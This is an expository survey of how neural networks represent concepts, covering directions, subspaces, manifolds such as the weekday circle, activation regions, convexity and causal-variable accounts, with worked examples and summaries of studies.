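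A concept's direction also changes between layers in language models. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed concepts through the layers in which they become easy to separate, and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.285 between a concept's direction at the start of those layers and at the end. A direction found at one layer therefore can't simply be reused at another. This isn't in itself a contradiction, since each layer may use different coordinates.

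The direction for one concept can also overlap with the direction for another. In one version of the synthetic images, the only red shapes were triangles. A network trained on these images classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. "Red" still received a high score for the class "striped triangle" because its vector partly represented "triangle". Vectors for different colours tended to point away from each other, so the vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

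Finally, a direction can depend on where the concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues made separate vectors for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left vector scored highly, while the right vector often did no better than chance. This difference is useful because it shows that the network is sensitive to position, which a general vector for "striped" would have hidden.

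A medical example shows how hard these problems are to spot. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and made vectors for signs that skin doctors look for. Many of the scores agreed across layers and matched what a doctor would expect. But when the contrast examples were images labelled as lacking the sign, the vector for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the vector for irregular ones. With random contrast images, the probes were right only 50–65% of the time. They concluded that neither set of vectors could support meaningful scores.

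### When an approximate direction is enough

Defenders of directions can accept nearly all of this and reply that a direction doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Nicolson and colleagues themselves recommend keeping concept vectors, but making them for several layers and checking that related concepts have the expected similarities.

How good a direction has to be depends on the job. A monitor only needs to put activations on the correct side of a boundary. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive a formula for a probe that learns a concept in one setting, such as red shapes, and then has to recognise it in another, such as blue ones:

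error ≈ Φ(−α · d / 2σ)

Here α is the cosine similarity between the concept's directions in the two settings, d is the distance between the average square and the average circle in the new setting, σ is the spread of the new activations along the probe, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that someone has adjusted the probe's threshold for the new setting. If d is four times σ, the error rate is about 2% for a perfectly aligned direction, 5% for a cosine of 0.8, and 16% for a cosine of 0.5. Yang and colleagues note that alignment in real networks seldom reaches 1, so the middle of this range is the most relevant. A 5% error rate may be fine for choosing which conversations a person should review, but not for blocking them automatically.

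Steering can also tolerate some error. In the king and queen example, the vector (1, −1) changed gender without changing language. The slightly wrong vector (1, −0.9) would raise the log-odds of "queen" by 1 and those of "roi" by 0.1, a side effect few users would notice. Steering more strongly would increase both effects proportionally.

This is a convincing defence of directions as tools if the errors are spread fairly evenly, but errors from overlapping concepts are not. A monitor for "red" that partly detects triangles will do well as long as red things are triangular, and will fail on inputs where only one of the two is present. An average error rate on familiar data won't reveal this, so anyone relying on the monitor has to test it on red circles and blue triangles.

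The defence also weakens the claim that the direction is the concept. If a direction for "three" can be a better or worse approximation, then it must approximate something else, which the direction can't define.

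## Concepts as subspaces and regions inside the network

A single direction for "three" can only approximate the concept, because many networks represent three fingers and a handwritten 3 along different directions. One response is to let a concept take up more of the activation space than a line. This would also help with concepts that have limits, such as "lukewarm". Moving along a direction for "warm" can only represent warmer water, but water that gets too warm is no longer lukewarm. Other concepts need more than one number, such as the days of the week, which form a cycle.

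### Subspaces

A subspace contains every point that we can reach by adding up multiples of a few chosen vectors. One vector gives a line through the origin, and two usually give a plane. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, define a concept as a subspace of activation space:

C = span(c₁, …, c_d)

The number of dimensions d can differ between concepts. A neuron or a direction is then just a concept with d = 1.

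Their method looks for such subspaces in an image classifier without using concept labels:

1. Take the activations at a late layer, with a separate vector for each location in each image.
2. Group the vectors so that a combination of a few vectors in a group can reproduce any other vector in it.
3. Find the main directions in which each group varies, and use them as c₁, …, c_d.
4. Split each new activation into one part per concept, plus a remainder that no concept covers.

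If only a weighted sum follows this layer, the parts' contributions add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Suppose the layer has three neurons, and the weights for "police van" are (2, −1, 3). "Livery" is the plane of the first two neurons, and "blue lights" is the third neuron. For the activation (1, 1, 0.5), livery contributes 2 − 1 = 1 and the lights contribute 1.5, for a total of 2.5. If the livery part were (0, 1) instead, livery would contribute −1. The same concept can therefore count for or against a class depending on its variety, which a single number for "how much livery" would hide.

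To test whether the concepts mattered to the classifier, Vielhaben and colleagues erased them from images one at a time, starting with the most relevant. Accuracy fell fastest when the concepts were subspaces that could lie at any angle to one another. Forcing the subspaces to be at right angles tended to produce one large concept covering the whole object, such as an entire dog, which is little more informative than a saliency map. The researchers also needed fewer subspaces than directions to account for a given share of the classifier's weights, but this is less impressive because each subspace has more dimensions.

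A subspace describes how a concept varies, but not which activations are instances of it. Every subspace contains the origin, and if it contains an activation, it also contains its negative. Deciding whether a photograph shows livery still requires choosing a threshold.

### Seven days on a circle

The best-known concept with more than one dimension is the day of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days in order around a circle. If Monday is day 0, the ideal position of day k is

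(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

To represent the days along one direction, we would have to project the circle onto a line. The table shows the result for the horizontal axis and for a direction tilted by 13 degrees:

| Day | Position on the circle | Horizontal direction | Tilted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | −0.22 | 0.00 |
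| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.90 | −0.78 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the horizontal direction. The tilted direction keeps Monday to Friday in order, but puts Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday. No direction keeps more than five consecutive days in order, because the projected value falls along one half of the circle and rises along the other. So a single direction can't represent the order of the whole week, although a linear probe can still pick out any one day, for example Monday as everything above 0.8 on the horizontal axis.

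The circle could be described as two concepts, one for each axis, so Engels and colleagues ask whether a representation is reducible. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes gives coordinates a and b that are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example. It is also reducible if it is a mixture of features that never occur together, such as one dimension for each breed of dog. The coordinates of a circle aren't independent, since a² + b² = 1 and b must be 0 whenever a is 1. The mixture condition is less clear-cut, because Monday and Tuesday don't occur together either. Real activations fit these definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues score how reducible each representation is. Of 1,000 clusters of dictionary features in GPT-2, the cluster for days ranked ninth on these scores. Engels and colleagues don't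 know why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle of weekdays, with questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as swapping the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too but can't do the arithmetic. It answered only 8 of 49 correctly, about what guessing would give.

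### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

A circle is a simple manifold, a shape that may curve overall but looks flat up close, like the surface of the earth. Lee, Canby and colleagues list several other curved shapes, including spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition and for the periodic table. These shapes matter for steering because a straight path between two points on a curve leaves the curve.

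In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered models along such curves instead. They found that distances along the curve matched distances between the model's output probabilities. For the days of the week, they drew a smooth curve through the seven average activations, and the output changed smoothly as they moved along it. Engels and colleagues had earlier found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday. Together, these results suggest that the model represents time continuously around the ring.

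Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, give good reasons to doubt this. The smooth changes came from steering at a layer close to the output. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B around the ring at layer 2, its behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. Low sensitivity to small changes in an activation is a sign that the network normally produces activations of that kind. They found seven areas of low sensitivity, one for each day, that stretched outwards from the centre like spokes.

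They then looked for something that the gaps between days might represent:

- Time of day shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.
- Uncertainty moved activations along a spoke and not between spokes. As a prompt went from "always on Monday" to an even split between two days, the activation moved towards the centre.
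- In excerpts from web pages, the text before a day moved all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven clusters with little in between.

The gaps could still represent something nobody has tried, and the link between low sensitivity and normal activations is not fully understood. Gupta and colleagues also point out that days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. For days, though, it seems best to say that the plane represents "day of the week", that each spoke represents one day, and that the researchers added the curve through the seven points.

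Such shapes may be common. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a method that rewrites activations as sums of vectors from a few subspaces, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses single directions. In the vision model DINOv3, most of the 32,000 concepts it found had two to four effective dimensions. One covered arches, with the foot of an arch at one end of the region and the top at the other. A method that searches for subspaces tends to find them, just as a sparse autoencoder tends to find directions. But each subspace could have used 16 dimensions and rarely used more than four, so the low number isn't simply a product of the method.

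Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a sparse autoencoder can capture a manifold as a whole, with a small group of dictionary features whose span contains it, or in pieces, with features that each cover one patch. In the second case, someone who reads the features individually will see many narrow concepts where the network has a single broad one.

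### Regions of any shape

Subspaces don't help when the instances of a concept are scattered. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate this with a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose the average activations are at the corners of a square:

| Striped | Not striped |
|---|---|
| Zebra (0, 0) | Cow (2, 0) |
| Tiger (2, 2) | Lion (0, 2) |

A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can easily tell the four animals apart. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the others. The point (1, 1) is halfway between zebra and tiger, and also halfway between cow and lion. A linear probe that gave the striped animals positive scores and the others negative scores would therefore have to give (1, 1) a score that is both positive and negative, which is impossible.

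Crabbé and van der Schaar drop the flat boundary that concept activation vectors rely on, because nobody trains the network to keep a concept's examples on one side of it. They assume only that the concept is smooth, meaning that two examples with nearby activations in a well-populated part of the space should usually both contain the concept or both lack it. A concept's examples may then form several clusters.

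To measure closeness they use a kernel κ, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. The concept density at an activation h is its average closeness to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones:

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, positive) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, negative)

Suppose κ is e^(−d²), where d is the distance, and a new photograph has the activation (2, 1.5). Its closeness is 0.78 to the tiger, 0.002 to the zebra, 0.11 to the cow and 0.01 to the lion. The density is about 0.39 − 0.06 = 0.33, which is positive, so the photograph counts as striped. This is almost the same calculation as the exemplar classifier's for penguins. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar use a support vector classifier, which draws a similar boundary but keeps only some of the examples. The concept activation region is the set of all activations on the positive side of the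 boundary.

A curved boundary has no single normal vector, so they also need a new measure of importance. The TCAR score is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region:

TCAR = (examples of the class inside the region) / (all examples of the class)

"Concept Activation Regions" compared its method with TCAV on handwritten digits, heartbeats and the CUB bird images. With 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept, its curved boundaries classified new examples more accurately than TCAV's flat ones, especially in later layers. TCAR scores were also much closer than TCAV scores to the true share of each class that had the concept, with a correlation of 0.86 for the birds, compared with 0.52 for TCAV. For instance, TCAV wrongly linked American crows to yellow wings.

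This comparison favours TCAR, because the two scores measure different things. TCAV measures whether the class score would rise if the concept became stronger. TCAR measures how often the class and the concept occur together, and its formula doesn't include the rest of the network. If every zebra falls inside the region for stripes, TCAR is 1 even for a network that recognises zebras entirely by their ears. Vielhaben and colleagues similarly object that the method can't measure how relevant a concept is to the prediction.

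### Convex regions

Regions of any shape include some very odd ones, and Gärdenfors has proposed a restriction. In his theory, a conceptual space has dimensions along which things can be more or less alike, grouped into domains such as colour, taste and sound. Sound, for example, has the dimensions pitch and volume. An object is a point in the space and a concept is a region. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, give a formal version in which the region C must be convex:

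if x and y are in C, then px + (1 − p)y is in C for every p from 0 to 1

A concept is convex if anything between two of its instances is also an instance. For example, any shade between two reds is red. "Red or green" isn't convex, because some shades between a red and a green are neither. "Lukewarm" is convex, although it has an upper and a lower limit. Tull and colleagues also allow for degrees. If two shades are red to degrees 0.9 and 0.4, the shade halfway between them must be red to a degree of at least √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

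Gärdenfors claims convexity only for natural concepts, roughly those for which many languages have a common word that children pick up without much teaching. His evidence includes how people divide up colours. He also argues that convex regions are easier to learn, because a learner who has seen two instances can infer that anything between them is also an instance, and that they help people agree on what a word means. Prototype theory also leads to convex regions, since assigning every point to its nearest prototype produces them.

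But whether a concept is convex depends on the space. In the square of four animals, "striped" isn't convex, because the midpoint between zebra and tiger is no closer to the striped animals than to the others. It could be convex in a space with a dimension for texture.

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested whether trained networks have convex regions. They studied five networks, which processed photographs, spoken digits, newsgroup posts, wrist movements and images of blood cells. For each class, they took the inputs that the network assigned to it and measured convexity at each layer in two ways:

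- For the Euclidean score, they drew a straight line between two activations of the same class, ran ten points on the line through the rest of the network, and counted how many it assigned to that class.
- For the graph score, they linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path between two members of a class, and counted how many of the steps in between belonged to the class.

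The graph score allows for curved regions. If a region is shaped like a banana, a straight line between its tips goes outside it, but a path through neighbouring points can stay inside.

With random labels, the graph score would be about 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.25 for the four kinds of movement. All the networks scored well above this baseline, and fine-tuning (further training on the labelled classes) generally raised the scores. But any clustering would beat the baseline, and Tětková and colleagues prove that these regions are always convex in the Euclidean sense at the last layer, so the main evidence comes from the scores at earlier layers.

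They also tested Gärdenfors's idea that convexity helps learning. Classes with more convex regions before fine-tuning tended to have higher recall afterwards, meaning that the network recognised more of their members. The correlation was 0.24 for the Euclidean score and 0.22 for the graph score. Correlations of this size account for only about 5–6% of the variation between classes, though Tětková and colleagues call the association strong. It is also unclear whether convexity helps a network learn a class or whether some classes are easier to learn and therefore both more convex and easier to recognise.

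Tětková and colleagues published a version of this work in *Nature Communications* in July 2025. Jensen (2025), writing for their university, reported that the more convex the regions are, the better a model learns a specialist task. This is true as a tendency, but the relationship is much looser than that wording might suggest. A follow-up paper, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), found that convexity in vision transformers also correlates with how well the networks match human behaviour.

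### Does the probe supply the concept?

The main objection to regions is that a flexible enough boundary can fit any labels. If someone flips a coin for each of a hundred photographs and labels the photograph a "blicket" when the coin lands heads, a kernel classifier with a narrow enough kernel can classify all hundred correctly by drawing a small region around each blicket. This would not show that the network has the concept of a blicket.

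Linear probes have the same problem to a lesser degree. In a layer with 512 neurons, a flat boundary can almost always separate sixty photographs into any two groups, including blickets and non-blickets. Testing on new photographs reveals the problem, because both probes will be right only half the time. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their regions this way and also ran a permutation test, which checks whether a probe does better than it would with shuffled labels. Nearly all of their regions passed.

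These tests rule out memorisation, but a probe can also do well on new examples by computing a concept that the network doesn't. Suppose one neuron encodes whether a person's left sock is black or white, and another does the same for the right sock. The four combinations form a square, with the matching pairs at opposite corners. A kernel classifier will learn "matching socks" and classify new photographs correctly, even if the network never compares the socks.

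Something like this could have happened with a network that Crabbé and van der Schaar trained to predict deaths from prostate cancer. They found that probes could detect the cancer's grade with 90–100% accuracy, and concluded that the network had discovered the grades. But doctors calculate the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so the probes may have calculated it themselves. The probes were linear, so avoiding curved boundaries doesn't remove the problem.

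Researchers can measure how much a probe learns on its own by using a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed for language in 2019. They give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe gets 95% on the real concept and 90% on the random labels, most of its success could be memorisation. This is a good check on a probe's capacity, but it doesn't show whether the network or the probe computes the concept.

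Another reply is to limit the probe's complexity, as Engels and colleagues did when they fitted their circle using only the five main directions of variation. It seems less arbitrary to base the limit on the layers that follow, so that the probe can't do more than they can. Vielhaben and colleagues use this argument to justify linear subspaces at the last layer, where only a weighted sum remains. If the two sock neurons were in that layer, no class score could depend on whether the socks match. Crabbé and van der Schaar calculated their TCAR scores at the last layer before the output, so a curved region there may describe the activations accurately without being something the network can use as a unit. The case for curved regions is better at earlier layers, because later layers could bring scattered clusters together.

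The most convincing reply is to intervene. Engels and colleagues moved an activation around the circle and the model's answer changed, which a probe's accuracy alone could not show. Intervening on a region is harder than intervening on a direction, since there is no single vector to add and a straight path may pass through activations that the network never produces. But an intervention can show that the model makes little use of information a probe can read. Gupta and colleagues found that small shifts around the ring followed the time of day, so a probe could have read a rough time from them. Yet when they asked the model when a train leaves and moved the activation halfway to the next day, the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

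## Concepts as causal variables

An intervention can show that a model doesn't use information that a probe can easily decode. Some researchers conclude that a concept should be defined as something one can intervene on. They argue that an explanation should identify why a model gave its output. "It answered zebra because of the stripes" implies that the answer would have been less likely without the stripes. A property that merely accompanies zebras can't support that claim, and it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what to change. On this view, a concept is a variable that could have had a different value, and it explains an output only if changing it would change the output.

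The last condition applies to explanations, not to concepts in general, because a concept can have no effect on a model.

Some people who treat concepts as causal variables mean variables in the world, such as whether the animal in front of the camera has stripes. Others mean hidden variables that researchers have to recover from data or activations.

### Changing the world and watching the model

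Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, take the first approach. Their concern is correlated concepts, which can mislead TCAV, as in the example of the white cats. If cars often appear beside bicycles, a method based on correlations could give "car" as an explanation even for a bicycle classifier that ignores cars. They therefore define the causal concept effect as

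CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(x) is the model's score and E is an average over images. The "do", which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that someone sets the concept to 1 (present) or 0 (absent) and leaves everything else alone. Without it, the formula would compare images that happen to show the concept with images that don't.

The two comparisons can give very different answers. Take 200 photographs, half of them showing savannah, and a model that looks only at the landscape:

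| | Striped animal | No stripes | Model's zebra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah | 90 photographs | 10 photographs | 0.8 |
| Elsewhere | 10 photographs | 90 photographs | 0.2 |

The striped photographs have an average score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the others average 0.26. The whole difference of 0.48 comes from the savannah, which is a confounder, a third factor linked to both the stripes and the score. The causal concept effect of stripes is zero, because if someone painted stripes on every animal or removed all the stripes, half the photographs would still show savannah and the average score would be 0.5 in both cases.

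We could also measure the effect of stripes here by comparing striped and plain animals within each landscape, but only because we know that landscape is the confounder. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the confounders in real photographs, so they prefer to change the image.

Goyal and colleagues built a similar case from pictures of a single coloured bar. A network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and 90% of the horizontal bars were red while 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data the network learned to ignore colour, and switching a bar's colour did not change the prediction. TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0, perhaps partly because it ignores the size of each effect. Anyone who took that score to mean that the network relied on colour would have been wrong. When the share was raised to 99%, the network did use colour,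 with a true effect of 0.58, while the plain difference between averages was 1.00.

Recolouring a bar is easy, but giving a photographed person different hair is hard. When the change is hard to make, a generator can be used instead. Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator that takes the concept as one of its inputs, then generated pairs of images that differed only in that input. In one test they pasted an object into 99% of the bathroom photographs and 1% of the shower photographs. The object's true effect on the classifier was 0.69, the generator's estimate was 0.65, and the difference between averages was 0.84.

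But the generator is trained on the same biased images, so it may add a car whenever it is asked for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the class has a large estimated effect and that a random label has none. An estimate that fails either check is probably wrong, but passing both does not guarantee that it is right.

### Rewriting restaurant reviews

With text, people can make the changes by hand. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal had been different. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or not mentioned. For example, a worker might take a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter, and make the waiter friendly. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then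 labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched what the editor had intended.

The benchmark makes it possible to compare a concept's effect on human ratings with its effect on a model's. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for people and for a version of the language model BERT that Abraham and colleagues trained to predict the ratings:

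| Aspect | Human ratings | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, though the model gives service noticeably more weight than people do.

They then tested how well explanation methods, including TCAV, could predict how each edit would change the model's output. They included a simple baseline for comparison. To predict what a friendlier waiter would do to the score, the baseline finds another real review with a friendly waiter and the same values for the other aspects, and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. No method predicted the direction or the size of the effects better than the baseline, and most did worse. One method that matched the baseline on direction removes a concept by deleting the directions that linear probes find, which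 is some support for concept directions.

The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, which knew which change the editor was making and used predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV had neither kind of information. But the result shows that a method can have a reasonable definition of a concept and still be poor at predicting what happens when the concept changes.

### When nobody can see the variable

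The workers could rewrite the reviews because people already know what service is. In the second version of the causal view, the variables are hidden causes of the data, which the field of causal representation learning tries to recover. This is difficult because different hidden variables can explain the same data equally well.

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, give the standard definition. A model's parameters θ are identifiable up to an equivalence ~ if

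P_θ(X) = P_θ′(X) implies θ ~ θ′

Any two models that predict exactly the same data differ only in ways we have agreed to ignore, such as the order of the variables or their units.

Suppose that pictures vary in size s and brightness b, which are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred at zero. The variables (s + b)/√2 and (s − b)/√2 are then also independent and follow that same bell curve. If each activation is a weighted sum of s and b, it is also a weighted sum of the new variables, so no amount of data of this kind can show which pair is the real one. Yet few people would call the second new variable a concept, since increasing it makes an object bigger and darker at once.

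Even after recovering the right variables, people need to know which is which. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat this as a problem of transferring names. They imagine a person with a row of knobs, one for each of that person's own concepts, who can watch the machine's variables while turning them. If turning the "colour" knob moves one machine variable in a predictable way, the person can name that variable "colour". The machine's variables are aligned with the person's concepts if two conditions hold:

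1. Each machine variable responds to only one knob.
2. As someone turns that knob up, the variable moves in one direction on average.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition, which researchers call disentanglement, is not sufficient for interpretability, although researchers often treat it as sufficient. A variable could depend only on an object's size but have its values for a hundred sizes in shuffled order, so that nobody could guess how it would change for a slightly larger object. Marconato and colleagues also prove that aligned variables are free of leakage.

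Their account describes the goal better than it explains how to reach it. It assumes that a person's own concepts are understandable by definition, and it is relative to that person, since "intraepithelial" is a useful name for a doctor but not for most patients. They also allow several variables to represent one concept together, as when a machine stores an object's position as an angle and a distance. The second condition then requires that the person can predict how the group will change, which only testing people can establish.

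Fokkema and colleagues do the matching with a method that has no tuning parameters. They first learn hidden variables from unlabelled data, then use a small labelled sample to find which variable predicts each human concept. Assuming the first step recovered the true variables, they prove how accurate the match will be for a given number of labels.

### Recovering only the concepts that matter

That assumption is demanding, because methods for recovering every hidden variable typically need about as many different datasets as there are variables. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to recover only the values of a few chosen concepts, up to order, scale and a constant shift. They define a simple concept as a direction a in the hidden space, and the concept's value for an input as the dot product a · Z, where Z is the input's position in that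 space. For "red", the value would be how red an object is.

Their data consist of one general dataset and several filtered for particular concepts, such as pictures of dark red objects. They prove that n + 2 datasets are typically enough for n concepts. For 5 concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions, that means 7 datasets instead of about 1,000. The proof assumes that the pictures preserve all the information in the hidden variables, that the filtering has normally distributed errors, and that the datasets are varied enough. In particular, for any two concepts there must be a dataset filtered for the first but not the second.

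This is a large reduction, but filtering data is not the same as intervening. The theorem guarantees that researchers can recover how red an object is, but not that changing the recovered value would change a model's output. Rajendran and colleagues steered a language model towards truthful answers, which raised its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions from 25.7% to 29.5%. An earlier steering method reached 28.8%. However, they assumed that the model had already learned truth as a direction, so this experiment hardly tests the theorem.

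*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, April 2026) uses no labels and treats concepts as hidden random variables that generate the activations. Such a model consists of a distribution Q, which describes how often each combination of concepts occurs, and a rule K, which describes the activations each combination produces.

One of their examples, given here with invented labels, shows how little we may be able to infer about concepts from activations. A neuron is on for half of all photographs. On one account, 75% of the photographs were taken outdoors, an outdoor scene turns the neuron on two times out of three, and an indoor scene never does. On another, half of the photographs show an animal, and the neuron is on exactly when there is one. Both accounts predict the same data. But when the neuron is off, the first implies a 50% chance that the scene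 is outdoors, while the second implies that there is certainly no animal.

Only further assumptions can decide between such accounts. Squires and Ravikumar's main theorem gives a recipe for finding out what a set of assumptions leaves open:

1. List the ways of redefining the concepts that are compatible with the assumptions about Q.
2. List those that are compatible with the assumptions about K.
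3. Keep the redefinitions that are on both lists.

In the example of size and brightness, assuming that activations are weighted sums leaves only linear redefinitions of the concepts. Also assuming that the concepts are independent and have equal variance leaves only rotations and reflections, including the troublesome one. If, in addition, at most one concept is normally distributed, little more than their order remains undetermined.

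The recipe also recovers a classic result about dictionaries. If each activation is a weighted sum of at most s dictionary entries, and no entry in any group of 2s entries is a weighted sum of the others, then the data determine the entries up to order and scale. The usual sparse autoencoder doesn't enforce the second condition, so it lacks this guarantee.

These theorems assume ideal data, with no sampling error, and require K to be reversible apart from a fixed kind of noise. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, extend the framework to data collected under several conditions, and work out when two models that agree on the observed conditions must also agree on new ones. This work identifies what researchers would have to check, but does not establish that independent or sparse concepts generated a given network's activations.

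### Matching a network to a simpler algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about the network directly. Researchers write down a simple algorithm, such as "answer 'zebra' if the animal is striped and horse-shaped", and propose which part of the network plays the role of each variable. They then use interchange interventions, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as swapping in activations from a run on another input. To test the part that supposedly represents "striped":

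1. Run the network on a striped deckchair and record that part's activation.
2. Run the network on a plain brown horse, but replace that part's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the network now answers "zebra", as the algorithm would if "striped" changed from no to yes.

This is stricter than Freiesleben's second condition, because the output has to change to what the algorithm predicts. The match is rarely perfect, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures how well the algorithm approximates the network by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the two agree. This score needs a baseline, because if the algorithm predicts no change for 70 of 100 swaps, a part of the network that has no effect on the output can score 0.7.

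A variable can be aligned in Marconato and colleagues' sense and still fail this kind of test. A person knows that heating a piece of metal changes its colour. Suppose a machine has one variable that follows temperature and another that follows colour, with no connection between them. Both will change when the metal heats up, because the two are linked in the world. But if researchers overwrite the temperature variable, the colour variable will stay the same, because the machine doesn't reproduce the causal relation between temperature and colour.

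### Which claims need an intervention

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often make causal claims without the evidence for them. They use Pearl's ladder of causation, on which each rung requires stronger evidence than the one below. For a language model that refuses some requests, the rungs look like this:

| Rung | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
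| Association | We can read from this layer whether the model will refuse | A probe that predicts refusals |
| Intervention | Changing this layer changes how often the model refuses | Changes to the layer across many prompts |
| Counterfactual | The model would have refused this prompt if the layer's activation had been different | The same prompt with the changed activation, and an account of what stays fixed |

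A probe alone can't rule out that an earlier layer influences both the activation and the output by separate routes. An intervention rules this out, but it doesn't show that researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal, since other parts of the network might have the same effect.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. This finding is about wording, and they don't say that half the results are wrong. They assigned claims to rungs partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without any causal meaning.

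Counterfactual questions, the top rung, may also be easier to answer for networks than for people. A patient can't both take a drug and not take it, but researchers can run a network twice on the same prompt and change one activation in the second run. They still need evidence that the change corresponds to a concept, and a reason for holding one part of the network fixed and not another. Joshi and colleagues consider it an open question when such changes answer counterfactual questions.

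Identifiability matters on every rung. If the sentiment and topic of the texts always change together, researchers can recover a variable that affects the output but cannot tell whether it is sentiment or topic.

Some researchers, including Neel Nanda and colleagues, prefer to judge a method by whether it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the real task, which depends on what the method has found. This reply is convincing for a safety monitor that must work on new kinds of prompts. It matters much less for someone exploring a model, who can discard an idea that stops working.

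### Concepts that won't change alone

The definition of the causal concept effect assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, for instance when concepts exclude one another. A photograph can't become a night scene and remain a noon scene. This case is easy to fix by treating time of day as one variable with several values.

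In other cases, a concept's effect is harder to define. To measure how gender affects a classifier for "doctor", Goyal and colleagues imagine replacing each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. This requires deciding whether her hair should also be the same length as his. Keeping the length the same excludes any influence that gender has through hair length, while letting it differ includes that influence. Both quantities are reasonable, and "the effect of gender" could refer to either.

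Some concepts can't change independently, even in principle, because they are made up of other concepts. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) treat "bicycle" as an effect of its wheels, frame and handlebars being arranged correctly. Goyal and colleagues instead treat the concept as a cause of the picture. If Kong and colleagues are right, nobody can remove the bicycle and keep its parts where they are, so it makes little sense to ask for the effect of "bicycle" with the parts held fixed. One can still ask what happens when the parts and the whole change together.

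A more practical objection is that the data takes a lot of work to produce. The restaurant benchmark covers four concepts in one kind of text, and it took thousands of rewritten reviews, each checked by several people. Language models can now do the rewriting with little human effort, but they might change the tone along with the service, much as an image generator might add a car to a bicycle. Abraham and colleagues' baseline suggests that matching real texts is sometimes good enough. But matching works only if people have labelled everything important, which Goyal and colleagues thought unrealistic for photographs.

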